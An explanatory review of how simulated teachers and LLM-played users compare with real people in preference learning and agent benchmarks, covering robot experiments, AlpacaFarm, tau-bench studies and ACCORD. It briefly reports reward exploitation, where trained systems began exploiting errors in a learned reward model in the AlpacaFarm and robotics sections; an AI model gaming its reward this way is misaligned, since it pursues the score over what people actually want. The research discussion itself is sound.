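The left-hand column comes from a separate test. Since the robot had received no feedback before the first round, people and the oracle could judge the same clips for every task. People's answers led to better scores on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain this. Early clips show a robot flailing, and people often called two of them equal. The oracle never did, because two totals are almost never identical. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a simulated teacher that declared ties could be more useful than the oracle.

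The early scores are misleadingly high, though. With people's answers, running scored 1.01 after the first round but averaged 0.40 up to the last. The early score was probably high because the policy trained on the engineered reward had learned very little by then, so almost any policy could match it. The robot is unlikely to have forgotten how to run. The early lead is clearest for standing and walking, but even for those tasks it is gone from the averages up to the last round.

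Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the late gap arises because people are less able than the oracle to guide the robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. This is plausible, because late clips may differ in small ways that the oracle measures exactly, but their other results only partly support it. In the last two rounds, people's labels matched the oracle's less often for walking, but slightly more often for standing and running. Standing has the largest gap, so a late drop in answer quality can't be the whole explanation.

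People also agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people had used the answers "first", "second" and "equal" equally often, and never "cannot tell", two randomly chosen participants would have given the same answer 40% of the time at the start and 63% at the end. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons became easier, which is in tension with their conclusion that labelling gets harder as the robot improves.

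Two other explanations fit the data. The gap opened when the questions stopped, so it may have arisen because nobody could correct the reward model any more. Until then, a new round of answers every 20,000 steps could correct errors the robot had started to exploit. Afterwards, the robot trained for 310,000 steps with the errors that remained. Alternatively, people may have agreed on an idea of good standing that differs from the one in the engineered reward. The score can't distinguish this from bad judgement, because it uses the same reward that produced the oracle's answers.

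### Matching labels and agreement

In the first round, the majority's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures don't measure how often people were right, because an oracle that never declares a tie disagrees with every human tie. If people had called 20% of pairs equal, the match could not have exceeded 80%.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sources of answers can produce similar policies even when the answers don't match closely. Their main example is running, which had the lowest match and the smallest difference in score. But early running scores are not very informative, so the late results are better evidence. Standing, the task with the lowest match over the whole of training, had the largest difference in score in the late results.

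They also tried to improve the training data by using only the pairs on which people agreed most. After the first round, 173 pairs were usable, and they trained separate policies on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest and a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
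| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low agreement was bad for every task, but high agreement was no better than a random selection, and for walking it was much worse. One likely reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, which teach the learner little. A random selection also includes pairs that people consider equal or nearly equal, and the learner needs some of those to find out which differences don't matter. (With only 173 pairs, the top and bottom hundred shared 27, so a cleaner split might have shown larger differences.)

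### What a majority of fifty hides

Each label in this experiment combines fifty people's answers, whereas a passenger in a car gives only one. Suppose each participant picks the better clip only 60% of the time, independently of the others. The better clip then wins a majority of the fifty votes about 90% of the time. The learner therefore receives labels that are nearly as reliable as an oracle's, even though each participant is close to guessing.

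Voting doesn't remove mistakes that people share, such as overlooking a half-hidden cyclist. Shared mistakes could explain a late gap between people and the oracle, because fifty votes would already have removed most of the independent mistakes.

Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show how consistent any one person was. Two people may disagree because they understand "walk" differently or because both are guessing. The difference matters for a system that serves one person, because the system can learn that person's unusual idea of walking but can't learn anything from guesses.

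Metcalf and colleagues say that their results justify using simulated teachers to develop methods and to test the parts of a method. However, a developer needs to know whether the method that works best with an oracle also works best with people. The researchers couldn't check this because they compared people with an oracle using only one learning method.

### A ranking of methods, tested on individuals

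Muslimani and Taylor compared two methods. Before the reward model receives any answers, they train it to assign the lowest possible reward to a large store of random behaviour. The robot then practises briefly, so that people don't have to spend time judging more random behaviour. In tests with simulated teachers, they added this initial training to four existing methods on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made learning significantly worse.

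They then recruited 16 people to train the system with and without the head start, using PEBBLE as the underlying method. Seven people taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, and twelve taught a cart to do the same with a pole attached to it (three did both). For each version, participants answered 40 questions about the pendulum or 48 about the cart. The clips lasted about two seconds, people could rewatch them as often as they liked, and a session took 60 to 90 minutes.

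The head start again helped significantly on both tasks, in either final performance or performance throughout training. On the cart task, the improved method did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. Each system learned from one person's answers instead of a vote, so this experiment is more relevant to a single passenger than the walker experiment. It's good evidence that a method's advantage over its unmodified version can carry over from simulated teachers to individuals.

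The conditions made this easier than usual. Participants received a description of the goal and advice on how to compare bad attempts. They were told that the clip in which the pole swings higher is better, even if both are poor, and that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. For the cart task, they were told that balancing and then falling is better than barely moving. They also watched examples of success and failure and did a practice round. Someone who follows this advice is applying the researchers' preferences, much as a simulated teacher does.

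Muslimani and Taylor also report that the method worked regardless of participants' gender, age, education or background in computer science. Their groups were too small to establish this or to rule out large differences. On the pendulum, the average final score was 642 for people with a computer science background and 328 for those without, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23) because only seven people took part. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. Other people who might one day train such a system may differ from the participants more than the participants differed from each other.

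### Seven sets of recordings

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers more tasks and finds a small average gap between scripted and human teachers, which suggests that little is lost when people replace the scripted teachers. Judging the size of that gap requires knowing how well the system would do with no answers at all. The robots in these tests learn from a fixed set of recordings, without practising. Many of the recordings already show fairly good behaviour, so a policy can score well by imitating them.

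The same paper reports scores for the usual training procedure when every reward is zero. Including them gives the comparison a more useful scale.

| Recordings | Reward always zero | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping, half by an expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, from a learner's practice | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, half by an expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
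| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The scripted teacher added 24.4 points to the zero-reward average, and people added 21.3, or 87% as much. That is still a good result overall, but on the expert walking recordings, the robot performed worse with human answers than with no reward information. Each figure is an average of five runs with a wide spread, so this may partly be chance.

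The method also needs only ten labelled pairs, whose labels it copies to 10,000 or 50,000 other pairs that look similar on video. Four people without a robotics background supplied the labels for the door, drawer, plate and puck tasks, and the labels for hopping and walking came from a data set published in 2023. With so few original labels, one unusual judgement can affect a large share of the training data, which might have happened with walking.

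Copying labels also introduces errors. On the puck task, only 67% of the copied labels agreed with the engineered reward, but the robot still scored well above the zero-reward level. Here too, the share of wrong labels poorly predicts how much they harm performance.

The comparison omits an eighth set of recordings, for hopping learned from a practice session. The researchers used only human labels for this set because they found that scripted labels didn't work, even in large numbers. If so, people succeeded on a task where the oracle failed, and omitting it makes people look worse. But a reference system that used simulated answers for most pairs scored 91.3 on these recordings, almost the same as the main method's 91.1, so the evidence isn't entirely consistent.

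### Answers that contradict the engineered reward

In some data, people contradict the engineered reward more often than they agree with it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, examined people's answers about a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the engineered reward 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in another. They call these contradictions noise and conclude that the quality of the human labels limits how well their method can do on these tasks.

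Noise is a strange explanation for such high figures, because someone who picks at random contradicts the reward on 50% of questions, and in the standard choice model noise alone can't push the expected share above that. The human data contain only 100 pairs, so chance could account for the excess. Coin flips would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time. But in that case, the answers contain no information about the engineered reward. If the excess isn't due to chance, people were judging by something else that often conflicted with the reward.

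The results of the policies trained on these answers make this even harder to explain. Yang and colleagues score the policies by the same engineered reward, and their method reached 70.2 on one pen data set and 89.0 on the other. A learner trained on answers that conflict with the reward should have scored badly. Perhaps the recordings already contained most of the skill, as in several of the tasks above, although another method scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with the same recordings and answers. Or perhaps people noticed something in the clips that leads to success later but earns little reward at the time.

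To support their interpretation, the researchers reversed a growing share of simulated answers about a four-legged robot. As the share approached 50%, the methods did worse and their own method's lead shrank. This shows how random errors affect the methods, but not that people's contradictions were errors.

A person can have good reasons to disagree with an engineered reward. Designers write these rewards so that a robot can learn from them, and they may include things that a viewer can't see. The hopping and walking tasks, for instance, reward moving forward but penalise using energy. If one clip shows a slightly faster robot that uses far more energy, the oracle may prefer the slower one, while a person asked to choose the better walk will sensibly pick the faster one.

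The advice that Muslimani and Taylor gave their participants can also conflict with an oracle's preferences. Suppose a reward gives one point for each step that a pole spends near the top. In a 50-step clip, a pole spinning in circles might be near the top for ten steps and score 10, while a pole that barely moves scores 0. An oracle using this reward would prefer the spinning pole, but a participant who follows the advice would prefer the still one.

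The instructions given to participants can also describe a different goal from the one the reward measures. Metcalf and colleagues show a robot that was trained to walk from people's answers, but both its feet leave the ground at once, so it is running. Policies trained this way still averaged 0.80 on the engineered reward for walking after the last round, so that reward doesn't seem to penalise running much. A participant who correctly rejected a running clip because it wasn't walking could have disagreed with the oracle.

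People's answers can still be wrong. Someone who watches two seconds of a robot hand turning a pen may be unable to tell which attempt is better. To find out whether people are making mistakes or judging by a different standard, researchers can ask the same person a question again or ask many people. If many people independently give the same answer, they either share a standard or make the same mistake. Other people could then compare the behaviour of the policy trained on the oracle's answers with that of the policy trained on people's answers, without using the engineered reward. The papers on the experiments described here report no such comparison.

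### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

The clips in these experiments all show things the robot did. A learner can also invent clips, so it is possible to ask about dangerous behaviour without carrying it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues built ReQueST, a system that does this, and tested it on simulated users (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, 2019).

ReQueST first uses recorded behaviour to learn a model of what tends to happen next in any situation. It then uses this model to compose new trajectories, and the user marks each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of trajectory: those on which its reward networks' predictions differ most, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike any the user has already marked. The trajectories with very high predicted reward help the user find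 errors in the reward model. For example, if one shows a car driving across the grass, the user can mark it as unsafe before any car does it.

To compose a question, the system maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the trajectory τ is as a question of the chosen kind, p(τ) is its probability under the learned model of the world, and λ sets the balance. A low λ allows informative but unrealistic clips, and a high λ keeps them close to what could really happen.

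One test used a simple map with a goal in the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. During training, the system always started near the goal, so a learner that got feedback only on real behaviour got none about the trap. When it later started in the opposite corner, it entered the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST got feedback on invented positions inside the trap, and its final policy never entered it. The researchers designed the map so that only a method using invented positions could succeed, and they describe the test as a sanity check.

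The best value of λ depended on the task. On the map, the system had to be free to invent positions it couldn't have reached. In a car-racing game, it did best when restricted to trajectories that were possible under its model. Reddy and colleagues point out that a user may find unrealistic images hard to interpret. But their simulated users answered from the true reward, so the experiments can't measure how often a person would be unable to tell what an invented clip shows. Strange clips are probably a bigger problem for people than for simulated users. If so, the best λ for people would be higher than in simulation.

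Another claimed advantage is that users can see what the system rates as good and bad. This lets them stop answering once they are satisfied, and check whether the clips the system is uncertain about are truly ambiguous. Simulated users can't make these judgements, so testing this part of the design also requires real people, who may be satisfied too early.

The car in the running example could use invented clips to show a passenger a dangerously close pass of a cyclist without endangering anyone. The passenger would still have to notice the cyclist, and a blurred or implausible clip could make that harder.

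### Assigned goals and people's own preferences

The experiments with assigned goals test whether people can recognise progress towards a goal that someone has described to them. In the running example, the researcher would tell participants to choose as a hurried passenger would, then count how often they picked overtaking. This would test whether participants can read the clips and follow the description, but it wouldn't reveal whether any of them is hurried.

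These experiments can therefore reveal where real people differ from an oracle by making slips or having trouble telling clips apart. They mostly exclude changes of preference, because the description of the desired behavior stays the same throughout, although people may apply it more strictly as the robot improves. They also exclude most cases in which people have no settled preference, because the researchers supply one. For example, a participant who has never cared how a two-legged robot stands can still look for the straighter posture if the instructions ask for it.

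All these difficulties remain in studies of people's own preferences, but researchers can't easily tell them apart. In a user study of batch active learning, where the learner asks several questions at a time, a robot threw objects and some participants were unsure how to compare two throws. They had to decide for themselves what makes a throw good, whereas with an assigned goal, such as hitting the nearer basket, the researchers could have told them what to look for. Without a true reward to check against, it's hard to know whether an inconsistent answer was a slip, a change of mind or a guess.

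In these studies, researchers can still ask participants to compare the results of two methods, as Basu and colleagues did in 2018 and Bıyık and colleagues did in 2019. This tests whether a ranking from simulation holds when people answer for themselves, which the assigned-goal experiments can't do.

The assigned-goal results are not necessarily a best case. People may do worse when they also have to work out what they want, as with throws or unfamiliar robots. But a regular passenger may know very well how closely they like a car to follow the one in front, and may judge that more reliably than whether a walk fits a stranger's idea of a good one.

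## Simulated users built from language models

Robotics researchers can use an engineered reward as the oracle, but nobody has written a formula that scores how helpful a chatbot's reply is. Researchers who work on language therefore build simulated users from language models. Some train a reward model on people's past choices and treat its scores as the true preference. Others give a language model a description of a person and have it write that person's side of a conversation.

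### A reward model as the true preference

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) studied which pairs of responses a chatbot should ask people to compare. For each prompt, a small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses, and the learner picked two. A much larger model, Gemini Pro, simulated the person comparing them. The researchers had trained it to score responses, using human choices collected by the AI company Anthropic. The simulator chose between the two responses at random, with probabilities set by their scores under the standard choice model with β = 1.

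In human choices held out of training, people picked the higher-scoring response 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. But the learner receives a random draw, which is less reliable than the scores. Two draws for the same question matched only 62% of the time on average, close to the hurried passenger's 61% on the van question.

Dwaracherla and colleagues doubt that one rater would contradict themselves this often, so they compare the simulator to a pool of raters. They point out that a learner trained on the simulator serves the pool's preferences more than any one person's. But they didn't measure how consistent single raters are, and the studies of repeated questions described earlier found that people often change their answers when the choice is hard.

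The comparison with a pool of people also holds for only one question at a time. In a real pool, someone who likes short replies will probably like them on the next question too. The simulator draws each answer independently from the same scores, so lasting differences between people become noise. A learner can't find groups with different tastes in these answers because the simulator has no such groups.

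The most successful learner used double Thompson sampling. It drew two reward functions at random from its belief distribution and had the simulated user compare the best response under each, so both responses had some chance of being the best. It needed about 3,000 questions to match a learner that used 30,000 randomly chosen ones. A learner that chose the questions on which its ensemble disagreed most did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining its estimates of responses it already rated as poor.

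A follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a similar simulator to train a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the new method matched a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers extended the fitted curves and predicted that a million choices with the new method would achieve as much as a billion with the standard one. Better questions explain only part of this gain, because the new method also updates the chatbot after every 64 answers, while the standard one collects all its answers first. The result therefore doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues, who found little benefit from choosing questions actively.

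In both studies, the simulator that supplied the training answers also judged the results. The researchers argue that their findings are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the learner, just as people may be more complex than the learner's model of them. With a larger simulator, the true reward may not be among the learner's candidates, which makes one of the conditions for convergence harder to meet. But the simulator still follows the choice model that the learner assumes, makes independent errors and never changes its preferences.

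A simulated user also doesn't get tired of reading. For example, the follow-up's selection rule favoured a pair of long answers that came with an article about a 1933 order on gold. The two answers reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. A person's choice between them would be informative only if they read the article and both answers carefully, and they might skim instead.

### AlpacaFarm and the value of inconsistent answers

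Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early check of simulated answers against human ones in *AlpacaFarm*. They prompted language models to choose the better of two responses. They used 13 combinations of model and prompt to imitate differences between people, and reversed 25% of the answers at random to imitate inconsistency within a person. They then used several methods to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 simulated choices and, separately, on human ones. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained models' responses to those of a fixed reference model, for the four methods used with both kinds of choices.

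| Method | Simulated choices and judges | Human choices and judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Write 1,024 responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Train on such high-reward responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Train on the chosen response from each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The order is the same in both columns. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, but that includes a raw model without any instruction training and ready-made systems such as GPT-4, which are easy to rank. The correlation was 0.94 for the six models they trained themselves, two of which learned only from examples of good responses. The evidence that a ranking of preference-learning methods carries over to real people therefore comes from four methods, whose order would match by chance one time in 24.

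When GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the 13 noisy annotators, its answers matched the majority of three people about as often as another person's did. By that measure it was a good substitute, but it was much more consistent than people are. One of its answers differed from the majority of three of its other answers 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the human annotators.

This consistency led to wrong conclusions. When the researchers trained on human choices, the results improved and then got worse, because the system had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward. The noisy annotators reproduced this decline. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, and it made keeping the best of 1,024 responses look much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicts the human results. A researcher who relied on the more consistent annotator would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong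 method.

The noise in the realistic simulator's answers helped predict how methods would behave with people, but those answers were not good data for training a chatbot. People preferred the model trained on them to the reference model only 43% of the time, about the same as before that training (44%). The figure was 50% for the model trained on answers from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% for the model trained on human choices.

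The noise was also not fully realistic because, like the mistaken teacher in B-Pref, the simulator reversed answers to easy questions as often as near-ties. The human annotators were not typical users. The researchers kept 16 of 34 candidates, and all 16 had agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

### People and language models in the same role

AlpacaFarm's annotators only chose between finished responses. In many newer tests, a language model plays a user throughout a conversation. τ-bench, for example, tests AI agents that do customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

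*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) both put people in the role of the customer.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 40 in each of nine groups (22 in one), from four countries | 451, mostly English speakers in the US |
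| Tasks | 18 from the shop | 165 from the shop and the airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Agent's success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Agent's success with simulated users | 50% | Up to 77.8% |
| Polite turns, people / simulated users | 19.9% / 39.2% | 15.3% / 49.0% (GPT-4o) |

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulated users and found that most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. People often began with a short, incomplete request, while the models tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, versus 29% of people's. The models also complained less. When something went wrong, a person might call the situation ridiculous, while the models tended to politely suggest another approach.

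Four models trained to imitate people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. For example, one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Simulated users can express more or less uncertainty than people do. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, and did so even when its instructions were perfectly clear. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its turns and used words expressing certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

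Zhou and colleagues combine such measures into an index of similarity to people. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulated users and H in people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The overall score averages the behaviour scores with the accuracy of predicted success rates and of satisfaction ratings. The best simulated user reached 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. But the behaviour scores compare only group averages. A simulator in which every customer hedges occasionally could get the same score as one in which most customers are sure and a few are very confused, although an agent would need to treat these customers quite differently.

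To see which tasks the simulation got wrong, Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with simulated users, then compared those rates with the results for people. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

The gap on the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would have had higher success rates in a second round of simulation too. This can't explain the gap at 60%, which is better evidence of a real difference, although there were only three tasks at each level.

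The simulation also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%, a difference that a single score from a simulated customer would not have shown.

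The researchers then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. Some of these mistakes may come from playing an assigned customer, since a person returning their own shoes knows which pair they want to return. The studies therefore show how people differ from language models when both follow a script, which isn't quite the same as showing how customers behave.

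Zhou and colleagues also found that participants often disagreed with the program about whether a task had succeeded. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program may have been too strict, for example by rejecting another valid solution, but participants may also have missed errors in their orders. GPT-5.1 was also a poor substitute for participants' judgement. It rated the agent as much more human-like than they did, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

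### Whether simulated users rank systems correctly

A simulated user that inflates every agent's score by 10 points could still rank the agents correctly. Neither τ-bench study tested this, because each compared people with simulated users on a single agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with another agent and found that the ranking of simulated users was mostly stable, but this did not show whether simulated users rank agents as people do. Comparisons between agents are unsafe at least when the agents are tested with different simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

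*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more direct evidence on ratings, using 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics or on writing a document. The best simulated users had a profile of a person's background and writing style, and their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements. If both sets of ratings are roughly normally distributed, the simulated users and the people would order about three in four pairs the same way. The simulated ratings are useful for finding large differences, but a developer choosing between two similar assistants would still need to ask people.

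Variety is also hard to get from one model. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks. It found a large gap, and some behaviour appeared only in the simulations. Combining pairs of models with different strengths narrowed the gap somewhat.

### AcCoRD and preferences that emerge during a task

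Most simulated users in these benchmarks start with fixed wishes and reveal them when asked. *ACCORD* (2026) adds preferences that are flexible or that appear during the conversation. It has 100 shopping tasks, with an average of about 5 preferences each, and 100 travel tasks, with about 11 each. GPT-5.1 plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference. The scores are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five agents tested. A score of 1 means that it satisfied every preference of that kind.

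| Preference | What the simulated user does | Shopping | Travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm but unstated, such as a shoe size | Reveals it only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Admits this only after the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock | Accepts a fallback only after learning that the original is unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
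| Triggered by new information | Mentions it only after the agent brings up that exact feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. No agent satisfied every preference in more than 30% of shopping tasks or 21% of travel tasks.

The agents asked surprisingly few questions. GPT-4.1 typically sent the user one message per shopping task. Requiring agents to decide before each step whether they were uncertain didn't reliably help. With this requirement, one weaker model asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

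A second call to a language model checks each of the simulated user's replies against the instructions and the conversation so far. If a reply is inconsistent, the simulated user has to rewrite it, up to five times. The check is meant to catch replies that reveal a triggered preference too early or accept a product that breaks a firm requirement. This makes the test fairer to agents but removes some ordinary human behaviour. For example, a traveller who has ruled out an airline might well accept it on seeing a convenient departure time, which the check would treat as an error.

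The researchers had another language model apply eight tests of whether the simulated user followed its rules, but they did not validate it against people. GPT-5.1 passed every applicable test in 94.4% of its shopping replies and 83.0% of its travel replies. But when an agent had mentioned the feature that should trigger a preference, GPT-5.1 revealed the preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. Agents therefore lost some points to the simulated user's mistakes, though not nearly enough to explain the 0.23. The researchers acknowledge that real users are noisier and that agents with better scores may not satisfy them more.

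The triggered preferences also differ from preferences that people form while answering. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper learns that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates and realises that they want them. But the script contains this wish from the start, and nothing the agent says can change it. The scoring counts the wish even if the plates never come up, so an agent loses points for buying shoes without them, although a real shopper who had never heard of the plates might be happy with those shoes. *ACCORD* is therefore a useful test of whether an agent can uncover a hidden preference, but it doesn't test whether the agent can help someone who hasn't formed one yet.

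### Simulated doubt and human doubt

Unlike a reward formula, these simulated users can still leave out an important detail, ask what a word means or accept a compromise. Researchers can also easily vary their wording and background. Simulated users are good at exposing some failures, such as an agent never asking for a shoe size, which is a problem whether or not the customer is realistic. An agent's success with them is weaker evidence, because real customers may be less patient and less clear.

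Uncertainty is harder to imitate. A model instructed to be unsure may write "I think I might prefer the first one" and still choose the first one every time. Enke and Graeber found that people give more variable answers when they are less sure. Counting hedging phrases can't show whether a simulated user's choices also vary more when it expresses doubt.

Instructing simulated users to behave more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling them to limit their politeness reduced the gaps for some of the worst-represented groups. Zhou and colleagues used their findings about people to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested them on 50 tasks. Some behaviour became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was a small test, and better instructions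 may exist, but making one behaviour more realistic doesn't guarantee that others will become more realistic too.

### Validation with repeated human answers

To find out whether a simulated user is inconsistent in the way people are, researchers need the same people to answer the same questions more than once. Suppose 75% of answers to a question favour response A. This could come from either of two very different groups:

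| Group | Two different people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% always choose A and 25% always choose B | 62.5% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |

If each person answers only once, a simulator that picks A 75% of the time fits both a varied pool, where 75% of people always pick A, and a set of hesitant individuals, who each pick A 75% of the time. The 62% repeat rate in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator therefore doesn't show which of the two it resembles. The τ-bench studies can't settle this for their simulated users either, because their conversations came from different people, none of whom was asked to repeat a task.

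A proper test would combine repeated questions with the other checks described earlier, such as rewording, and give the same sequence to simulated people, each with a fixed profile. Whether the simulated people can see their earlier answers matters, because human participants may remember theirs.

Researchers also have to compare the language model with people question by question. They can make a model's answers more or less consistent by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. They could therefore match the average human repeat rate with a model whose answers vary on easy questions and stay the same on hard ones, while people tend to do the opposite.

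Such a test is practical for simple choices. If the simulated repeat rate is 75% and the human rate is 80%, about 560 repeated answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In practice, researchers would need more because answers from the same person are not independent, and many more to compare individual questions. Conversations are harder to repeat, since the agent may respond differently the second time. Researchers could instead stop a recorded conversation at a fixed point and ask the same person for the next reply on two occasions.

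A simulated user that closely matches real people may still lead developers to choose the wrong system. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. They also recommend keeping the conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to test it. For preference learning, the test conversations should also come from new people, because a simulator can otherwise do well by imitating particular individuals.
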